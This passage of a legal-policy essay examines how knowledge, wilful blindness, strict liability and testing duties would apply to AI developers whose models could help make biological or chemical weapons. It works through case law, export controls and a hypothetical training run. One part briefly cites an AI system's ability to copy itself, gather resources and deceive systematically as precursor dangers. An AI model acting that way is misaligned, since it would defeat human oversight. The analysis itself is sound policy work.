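Supermicro's position is less clear. Prosecutors describe its compliance team as a victim of the deception. But Liaw was a senior vice-president, and the US attorney said the defendants acted to drive sales, which would have benefited the company. If a jury accepts that, the same rule could attribute Liaw's knowledge to Supermicro. The absence of charges may therefore reflect prosecutors' discretion as much as any legal protection.

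People can also use a separate company to distance themselves from the facts. Frederic Bourke, an American investor, joined a venture to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company. The venture's promoter was bribing officials, and in *United States v. Kozeny* (2011) an appeals court upheld Bourke's conviction for conspiring to pay the bribes. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, list the evidence that he was aware of a high probability of bribery. He knew that corruption was pervasive in the country and that privatisations were especially prone to it. He also knew of press reports about the promoter's past, and he had placed shell companies between himself and the promoter, a structure that was supposed to protect him.

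That argument fails if the division has an ordinary business explanation. Suppose one company sells toxicity data, a second trains a chemistry model on it and a third rents the model to a weapons laboratory. Each might know only its own harmless part. They have not conspired, because they never agreed to help the laboratory. The collective knowledge doctrine combines only what the employees of a single company know.

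A legislature could require each company to pass certain facts to the next, or treat related companies as one. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that export law already treats related chip buyers as one. A sale to a subsidiary in Singapore needs the same licence as a sale to its parent in Beijing, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by dealing only with the subsidiary. This approach doesn't reach independent firms, because they have no common owner.

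### Claiming a lawful general purpose

A developer can describe the purpose of dual-use work as "general scientific research", and the description may well be true. Courts have dealt with similar claims by looking at the product and how the seller promoted it.

In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court heard a case about a shop that sold pipes and other drug equipment. The statute covered items "primarily intended" for use with illegal drugs. The Court held that this phrase referred to an item's likely use, not to what the seller wanted. Prosecutors still had to show that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the items with drugs, but not that any particular customer would. A similar test would cover an AI model built only to design toxins, but rarely a general-purpose one.

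In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), two companies gave away file-sharing programs that had lawful uses, but people mostly used them to copy music and films illegally. The Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' copyright infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting that infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that had lost in court, and their advertising revenue grew with use. They had also built no filters, but the Court noted that this alone would not have been enough to make them liable.

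By analogy, releasing a biology model without safeguards would not prove a weapons purpose. Advertising it to people whom other developers had banned for asking about weapons would be much stronger evidence. *Grokster* was a civil case, though, and a criminal court would require stronger proof. The approach also works only when a developer's conduct contradicts its stated purpose. If its plans, training data and advertisements all fit a lawful purpose, a court would have no evidence of an unlawful one.

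### Wilful blindness and the missing test

A developer can also avoid knowledge by not running the test that would reveal a danger. The doctrine of wilful blindness addresses this. The leading modern case, Global-Tech v. SEB, concerned a patent on a deep fryer.

SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied it. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems but did not mention the copying. The lawyer found no problem, and Pentalpha supplied its fryers to American retailers. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent.

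In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled for SEB by eight votes to one. Liability required knowledge, but wilful blindness was an adequate substitute. The Court set two requirements:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it would cover recklessness, but found enough evidence to satisfy the stricter one. Pentalpha's chief executive held US patents, knew how patent markings worked, and could give no good reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine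 from criminal law, and criminal courts have since used the Court's two requirements.

Suppose an AI developer releases a model without running a standard test of whether it can help design nerve agents. The table shows how *Global-Tech* would apply to four versions of the facts.

| What managers believed | Why they skipped the test | Wilfully blind to the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| The model very probably has the ability | They wanted no bad result on file | Yes |
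| The model very probably has the ability | They wanted to release it on time | Doubtful, because they were avoiding delay rather than knowledge |
| There is a one-in-ten chance | They wanted no bad result on file | No, because 10% is not a high probability |
| They never considered the question | Nobody thought of testing | No, although they may have been negligent |

The third row is the most troubling for AI. *Global-Tech* sets the same minimum probability however severe the harm would be. It therefore makes no distinction between a 10% chance that a product infringes a patent, an ordinary business risk, and an alarming 10% chance that a model can help strangers make a nerve agent. A recklessness standard handles this better because a court can weigh the size of the harm when deciding whether the risk was justified.

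It is also open to argument whether a company policy can meet the second requirement. Some technology firms tell engineers not to read other companies' patents. In *Motiva Patents v. HTC* (2019), a federal judge in Texas ruled that such a policy could amount to wilful blindness and let the case continue. In 2016, another judge in the same district found a similar allegation insufficient in a case involving Apple. A developer with a general policy against testing for weapons skills could face the same uncertainty.

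The missing test would leave even the managers in the first row ignorant only of what the model can do, not of what any customer plans, so it matters most under a law that depends on a model's abilities.

### How liability can discourage testing

A firm may prefer not to test its product if a bad result would create liability and having no result would not. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner made this argument about toxic chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Injured people had to prove that a chemical caused their illness, so a manufacturer that had never studied its product was harder to sue than one that had.

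Chemical regulation in the United States created a similar incentive. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies had to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but they generally did not have to test a chemical unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered tests. The EPA usually needed some evidence of danger or widespread exposure before it could do so. In 1998 it reviewed about 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found no publicly available basic toxicity data for 43% of them, and a full set for only 7%.

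The figures do not prove that companies chose ignorance, since some may have had unpublished studies and others may have wanted to save money. But the EPA estimated that a full set of basic tests cost about $200,000 per chemical, which is not much for a product sold by the million pounds.

Companies had also kept results to themselves. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap fines at $1 million per company for those that handed over studies they should already have reported, and it received more than 10,000 studies.

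In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell modelled firms' decisions to test their products under two rules, one that makes firms publish what they learn and one that lets them keep quiet. If firms can keep quiet, testing is attractive because they can advertise good results and withhold bad ones. If they have to publish, a bad result reduces their sales, so some don't test. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of the information that exists, but there may be less information to disclose.

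In the model, however, firms that are strictly liable gain nothing by staying ignorant, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Knowledge rules are worse in this respect because they make ignorance a defence. The model's result assumes that firms can pay for the harm they cause, but no AI company could pay for the harm from a pandemic.

### Remedies for strategic ignorance

**Mandatory testing** removes a developer's choice not to test. If the law requires a nerve-agent test before release, skipping it is a violation, and nobody has to prove what managers believed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests.

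The main danger is a test designed to find nothing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) examines this problem among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59% did. In a randomised trial, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator resembles the factories under the old system.

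Mandatory tests also cover only the dangers a regulator has thought of. Developers will often be the first to suspect a new danger, so they need a reason to look beyond the required list.

The law can **protect good-faith testing**. Texas offers a defence for violations found through testing, and Britain plans one for authorised testers of image models. A broader rule could stop prosecutors from using a test result to prove knowledge if the developer reported it promptly and fixed the problem before release. Without those conditions, the rule would also protect a developer that found a danger and released the model anyway.

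**Credit for disclosure** works after something has gone wrong. Cadence got only 20% off the maximum criminal fine because it had not reported itself and had not volunteered some relevant messages. By contrast, the EPA can waive all of the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which has collected more than two million reports since 1976. But a pilot already knows about the mistake, and the report takes a few minutes. Credit does less to encourage an expensive search for a problem that may not exist.

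**A presumption against developers that skip standard tests** would treat them as knowing what the tests would have shown, unless they could prove otherwise. This would cover the cases in the last three rows of the table, which *Global-Tech* probably does not cover. The presumption is easier to use in civil cases, because the US Constitution forbids judges from telling a criminal jury that it must presume an element of the crime. A judge can still tell the jury that it may infer knowledge if the evidence supports it.

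The timing of a penalty affects how large it must be to encourage testing, as some invented figures show. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. The test costs $1 million, and a bad result would mean $50 million in delays and safeguards, so testing costs $6 million on average. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing harm that investigators trace back to the developer. Under a presumption that applies only after such harm, a developer that skipped the test would be fined in one case out of 200. The fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion to make testing cheaper. If a regulator checked every release for a test report, a fine of just over $6 million would be enough.

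With the same figures, protection and credit would reduce the legal cost of a bad result, but the developer would still have to spend the $50 million. A company in a close race with competitors may fear the delay more than any lawsuit.

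## Acting before harm: one training run under each rule

A company that fears delay more than lawsuits may go ahead with a dangerous project unless somebody can order it to stop. A hypothetical training run shows when each rule would allow such an order.

Suppose a California developer plans to train a general model for businesses, schools and laboratories, using 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Before training, its scientists forecast an 80% chance that the model will be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The managers don't want the model to have this ability, but they expect filters to block harmful requests, so they go ahead. Tests show that the finished model has the ability.

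A Chinese company then asks for a copy without filters and with extra training on how particles spread through air. It says it is developing vaccines, but its delivery address belongs to an army research institute.

The table assumes that the developer sells the model in the EU and, for the British rules, does the work in the UK. It also assumes that the Home Secretary has already listed weapons design as a precursor skill under the British superintelligence bill.

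| Rule and status | Before training | After testing | At the customer's request | What officials must prove | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Applies | Applies | No new duty | More than 10²⁵ operations | European Commission, for EU sales only |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No | No | No | More than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody |
| US export controls (in force) | No | Only if BIS sends a notice | Depends on the military use | Knowledge that the work may assist biological weapons or military intelligence | BIS |
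| US outbound investment rule (in force) | No | No | Only if the developer invests in the customer | Knowledge or reason to know of the customer's AI work | Treasury |
| Section 175 on biological weapons (in force) | No | No | Only if the developer knows of a weapons programme | Knowing help with a biological weapon | A court, by injunction |
| US research policy (condition of federal funding) | No | No | No | A substantial risk of a listed outcome in funded research | Funding agency |
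| US terrorist-support laws (in force) | No | No | Only if the customer is a designated group or plans a listed crime | Knowledge of the group or the crime | A court, if the group is designated |
| Texas AI Act (in force) | No | No | No | One of the forbidden intents | A court, after 60 days' notice |
| UK section 72 (passed, not in force on 25 August 2026) | No | No | No | A tool made for child abuse images | Police |
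| British superintelligence bill (not law) | Uncertain | Probably | Applies | Recklessness at first, then intention | Home Secretary |
| Sanders and Casar bill (not law) | Applies | Applies | Applies | Ability to help design weapons; no stated mental state | A new federal department |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | Applies | Applies | Applies | More than 10²⁴ operations | Member governments |

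### Before training

Of the laws in force, only the EU AI Act applies before training. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will exceed 10²⁵ operations. This duty applies regardless of the forecast or what the model can do. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to train, but the Commission can later restrict sales of the model in the EU.

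California's law misses the run by 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Even above the threshold, the developer would not need a licence to train.

The managers know a lot about the model, but Section 175 requires a link to somebody's biological weapon, and the export rules require knowledge of a prohibited use or user. Before training there is no weapon, export or customer, so neither law would apply even if the scientists raised their forecast from 80% to 99%.

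A test based on expected results fits the facts much better. The 2026 US research policy covers experiments with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, and an 80% chance would surely qualify. But that policy restricts federal funding for life-sciences research, and this developer is a private company that is training software.

Results also matter under the British draft, though its effect before training is uncertain. Prosecutors would have to show a substantial risk of a system that could seriously damage national security by getting round the state's defences. The scientists forecast a different danger, that the system would help with a virus. The presumption of risk in ControlAI's draft depends on an improvement in a listed skill. No such improvement has happened yet, so prosecutors would have to argue that planning the run is "materially connected" with a future improvement.

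Under section 26 of the draft, the Home Secretary could suspend the run without waiting for a prosecution if they reasonably believed that the developer was likely to break the Act and that continuing the run would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The forecast would help to justify the order.

### After testing

The test results don't change the developer's position under most current laws, because the developer still knows of nobody who plans to make the virus. BIS could issue a notice requiring a licence to send the weights abroad, but it could not use its export powers to stop the developer from running the model in California for American customers.

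The British draft would become much easier to apply. Weapons design counts as a listed skill only if the model can exercise it "independently", but a model can meet that condition even if a person merely carries out its instructions. A model that guides a novice through each step could therefore qualify, and the test results would then trigger the presumption of risk.

Section 29 would also let the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction if a listed skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary could order the developer to stop using the model even if the developer had broken no rule. Each direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after a review and a statement to Parliament. Ignoring a direction without a reasonable excuse would be a crime.

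This power does not depend on what the managers intended, because stopping a dangerous activity does not require blaming anyone. But the Home Secretary has to learn of the test results before using it. The draft would allow inspectors to test a model themselves and to prevent the developer from watching.

### When the customer asks for its own version

Export law is more useful once there is a customer, but "military use" is too broad a description to settle whether the developer needs a licence. The service controls in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, current to August 2026, cover support for biological weapons and Chinese military intelligence, but not for every activity of a foreign army.

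The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed extending these restrictions to ordinary military users, but the change does not appear in the August 2026 text. Section 744.21 separately restricts exports of certain items for ordinary military use. For China, it applies only to listed items, and a general AI model is probably not on the list.

The result therefore depends on what the army institute does:

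- If it makes vaccines for soldiers, the developer probably doesn't need a licence.
- If it works for military intelligence, the developer needs a licence, and BIS will normally refuse one.
- If it is developing a biological weapon, the developer needs a licence, and BIS must refuse one if the work would make a material contribution.

The delivery address and the request to remove the filters are red flags, so the developer has to ask more questions. The rule covers a service that the developer knows "may assist" a prohibited use. If the customer gives a vague answer, a court would probably require that the developer was aware of a high probability that the institute had a weapons programme, and then ask whether the customised model might help that programme. If a mere possibility of assisting a prohibited use were enough, teaching almost any advanced biology would need a licence.

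BIS can settle the matter with a notice, which requires only that the activity "could involve" prohibited support. An official can give the notice by telephone if a signed letter follows within two working days. A licence from BIS does not protect the developer from criminal statutes such as section 175.

Publishing the weights would not avoid all of these restrictions. Freely available software falls outside the controls on items, but an American who customised it for a biological weapons laboratory could still be providing prohibited support.

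The British draft's main purpose test would also apply at this stage. If the developer deliberately makes the customised copy better at spreading a virus, it is setting out to improve weapons design, which it was not doing when it trained the general model. A biological version of section 72 could apply for the same reason, though the developer could dispute this if the adaptation also served vaccine research.

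The example supports the view that end-use rules work best for identifiable customers and specialised tools. The request gives officials a particular user to investigate and a product with fewer innocent explanations. Before the request, the same rules barely affect a developer that foresees danger but wants no harm. They are weak at that stage because of what they require the developer to know, not because they depend on a mental state. A rule triggered by knowledge of what a model can do would apply as soon as the tests were finished, and could apply before training if it also covered forecasts.

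### Strict liability and precise thresholds

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) argues that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) should not depend on intent. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Some campaigners define the systems they want to ban as those that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez objects that a rule based on that outcome would take effect too late, since nobody would be left to enforce it.

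She wants strict liability for "precursor" abilities that make a catastrophe possible. Her examples, meant only as illustrations, are an AI's abilities to copy itself without human help, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive systematically. She compares these with the precise figures in nuclear controls, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

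Ordinary criminal law tolerates vague boundaries, such as the line between murder and manslaughter. Hernandez argues that vagueness is more dangerous in AI law, because society can survive a wrong murder verdict but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She also expects company lawyers to exploit any vagueness, much as multinationals avoid tax without breaking the law, and a ban that companies could avoid 80% of the time would be useless.

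Strict liability would work well for part of the hypothetical. If the law banned any model that could guide a novice through making a virus, officials would have to prove only the test result, and the developer's commercial purpose would be no defense. The developer's 80% forecast would give it a strong reason to cancel the run.

Her nuclear examples, however, show only that a precise number can work well as a reason for scrutiny, not that crossing it should automatically be a crime. International inspectors use the plutonium figure to plan their checks, because a bomb may be possible with that amount, but the figure is not the limit of a general ban. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports.

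The fairness objection is strongest when the penalty is prison. Suppose another developer forecasts a 1% chance of the dangerous ability and takes every reasonable precaution, but the model develops the ability anyway. Under strict liability, the developer would be as guilty as a company that trained its model to make viruses. Criminal law generally reserves strict liability for minor offences. Hernandez expects an AGI ban to start with civil fines, which would be easier to defend, but she worries that companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business.

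Strict liability can also cover too many people. FedEx complained that export officials held carriers strictly liable for delivering packages to parties on the Entity List, while its customers were liable only for knowing violations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, FedEx argued that this effectively forced it to "police the content of its packages". The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, upheld the government's interpretation, partly because it deferred to the government on national security. An AI law written the same way could make a cloud provider liable for a customer's dangerous model even if the provider had no practical way to find out what the model could do.

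Courts may be less accepting outside national security. The D.C. Circuit (2024) set aside a $1 million fine against Amazon, whose warehouses had handled illegal plant and animal products for overseas sellers. The government had accused Amazon of aiding and abetting the imports, and the court followed the Supreme Court's view that aiding and abetting generally requires conscious participation. The two cases involved different statutes, so they do not directly conflict. A legislature that wants strict liability for companies that assist AI developers should still say so clearly.

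Precise thresholds also become obsolete, which is less of a problem for plutonium because its physics does not change. In a reply to Hernandez, one reader recalled that about four months after OpenAI announced its o1-preview model, researchers had added similar reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000. A capability threshold is less vulnerable to this than a compute threshold, but users can also find new abilities in a model after it has passed its tests.

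A precise threshold can cover the wrong things from the start. An example from the same discussion was the former US ban on assault weapons, which depended partly on features such as a gun's appearance and left powerful hunting rifles legal. Another reader preferred to start with an overly broad ban and narrow it as scientists learned more, because waiting for a perfect definition would use up the time available. At first, that approach would mostly burden harmless research, and the legislature might never narrow the ban.

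Hernandez cites US export law as an example of liability regardless of intent, but only some civil penalties work that way. The U.S. Code reserves prison for wilful violations. Export law therefore supports imposing fines, regardless of intent, for crossing a clear line, but it also supports the critics' view that prison should require fault.

Strict liability for a dangerous ability could also discourage developers from testing for it, because a bad result would itself prove a violation. An ability can stay hidden until someone looks for it, so officials would need to require the test or run it themselves.

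### Mental state as a shield in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would have used intent and recklessness standards to protect developers. It covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting largely on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

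A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

- it did not cause the harm "intentionally or recklessly"
- it published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- it published a transparency report when it released the model.

Suppose the California developer releases its model with filters that its own tests have shown to be weak. A novice gets past them and makes a virus that kills 200 people in Chicago. Without the bill, the families could argue that the release was negligent, but the bill would require them to prove recklessness if the developer had published its documents and followed its protocol.

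The forecast and test results would be the families' best evidence because they show that the developer knew of the danger. A developer that had made no forecast would be harder to call reckless. The bill limited the advantage of not forecasting by requiring a protocol that described tests for reasonably foreseeable harms. But developers would have chosen their own tests, and could have skipped writing new documents for a model if they did not reasonably foresee a material difference between it and one they had already evaluated.

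Another clause would have treated a developer that had a protocol as complying if it accepted the EU's safety requirements or signed a testing agreement with a federal agency. The clause referred to the whole subsection that contained the shield, including the words on recklessness, so a developer might have argued that an agreement protected it even if it had been reckless. A court would probably have rejected that reading.

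The bill would have given this developer a reason to spend more on computing, whereas regulatory thresholds usually give companies a reason to stay below them. It protected models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. On H100 chips at 40% efficiency, the hypothetical run would take about 42 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $84 million at $2 an hour and $126 million at $3.

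OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, since intentional and reckless developers would have remained liable, but the protection against negligence claims was very broad. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, as saying that 90% of people in its Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Because the poll asked about a complete exemption, it does not show what voters thought of a conditional one.

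SB 3444 never received a recorded vote. After several committee deadlines passed, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The legislature passed a different bill that month, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July. The act requires large AI companies to have risk frameworks, in addition to the yearly audits.

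### Combining the triggers

A legislature could use different triggers for different purposes: a compute threshold to require reports, knowledge to require a developer to stop or seek a licence, an official notice to settle doubtful cases, and intent or recklessness to justify prison.

A reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations would require the California developer to disclose its plans and its forecast before training, whereas under California's current threshold it would report nothing. The lower threshold would also cover many harmless models, but filling in a form is a tolerable burden. The law would have to require a forecast from every developer above the threshold, because a duty to disclose only existing forecasts would encourage developers not to make them.

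The duty to stop or seek a licence should depend on what the developer knows about the model's abilities as well as its users. If the law adopted the export definition of knowledge, a developer that forecast an 80% chance of the dangerous ability would be aware of a high probability, and so would need a licence before training. A developer that forecast a 10% chance could begin but would have to stop if tests confirmed the ability. Because the model might also help to make vaccines, the official reviewing the application could allow training in a secure facility but forbid release.

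The same approach would cover the customised copy. Its extra training might use too little computing power to trigger a new report, but the developer would already know that the underlying model could help make a virus. The customer's request would be another reason to seek a licence.

Official notice, such as a letter naming the army institute, would help if the developer honestly could not tell whether the institute made vaccines or weapons. Mondaq's article on the May 2025 export guidance argues that published guidance can itself give exporters "knowledge". That may be true of a general risk, but the developer cannot learn anything about this customer from guidance addressed to a whole industry.

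A notice could also stop a domestic training run if the legislature created a power like section 29 of the British draft. A minister might misuse that power or be wrong. The draft requires the minister to give grounds and consider less restrictive measures, but creates no special right of appeal. A better version would let the developer quickly challenge the order before a judge who could see secret evidence, and would keep the model switched off during the challenge.

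Criminal penalties would then depend on how the developer responded. If it reported the forecast, obtained a licence and followed its conditions, its managers would not go to prison just because the model turned out to be dangerous. If the managers ignored an order to stop, prosecutors could prove intent from the order and what they did next. Recklessness would cover managers who released the model with filters they knew were weak, before any official had reviewed the test results.

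The penalties also have to give developers a reason to be honest. Under the British draft, recklessly risking a superintelligence could mean life in prison, while deliberately concealing required information carries a maximum of two years. Managers who had just seen the virus test might decide it was safer to hide the result. A mixed law should punish concealment much more severely than the draft does and protect a developer that stops and reports the result within a day.
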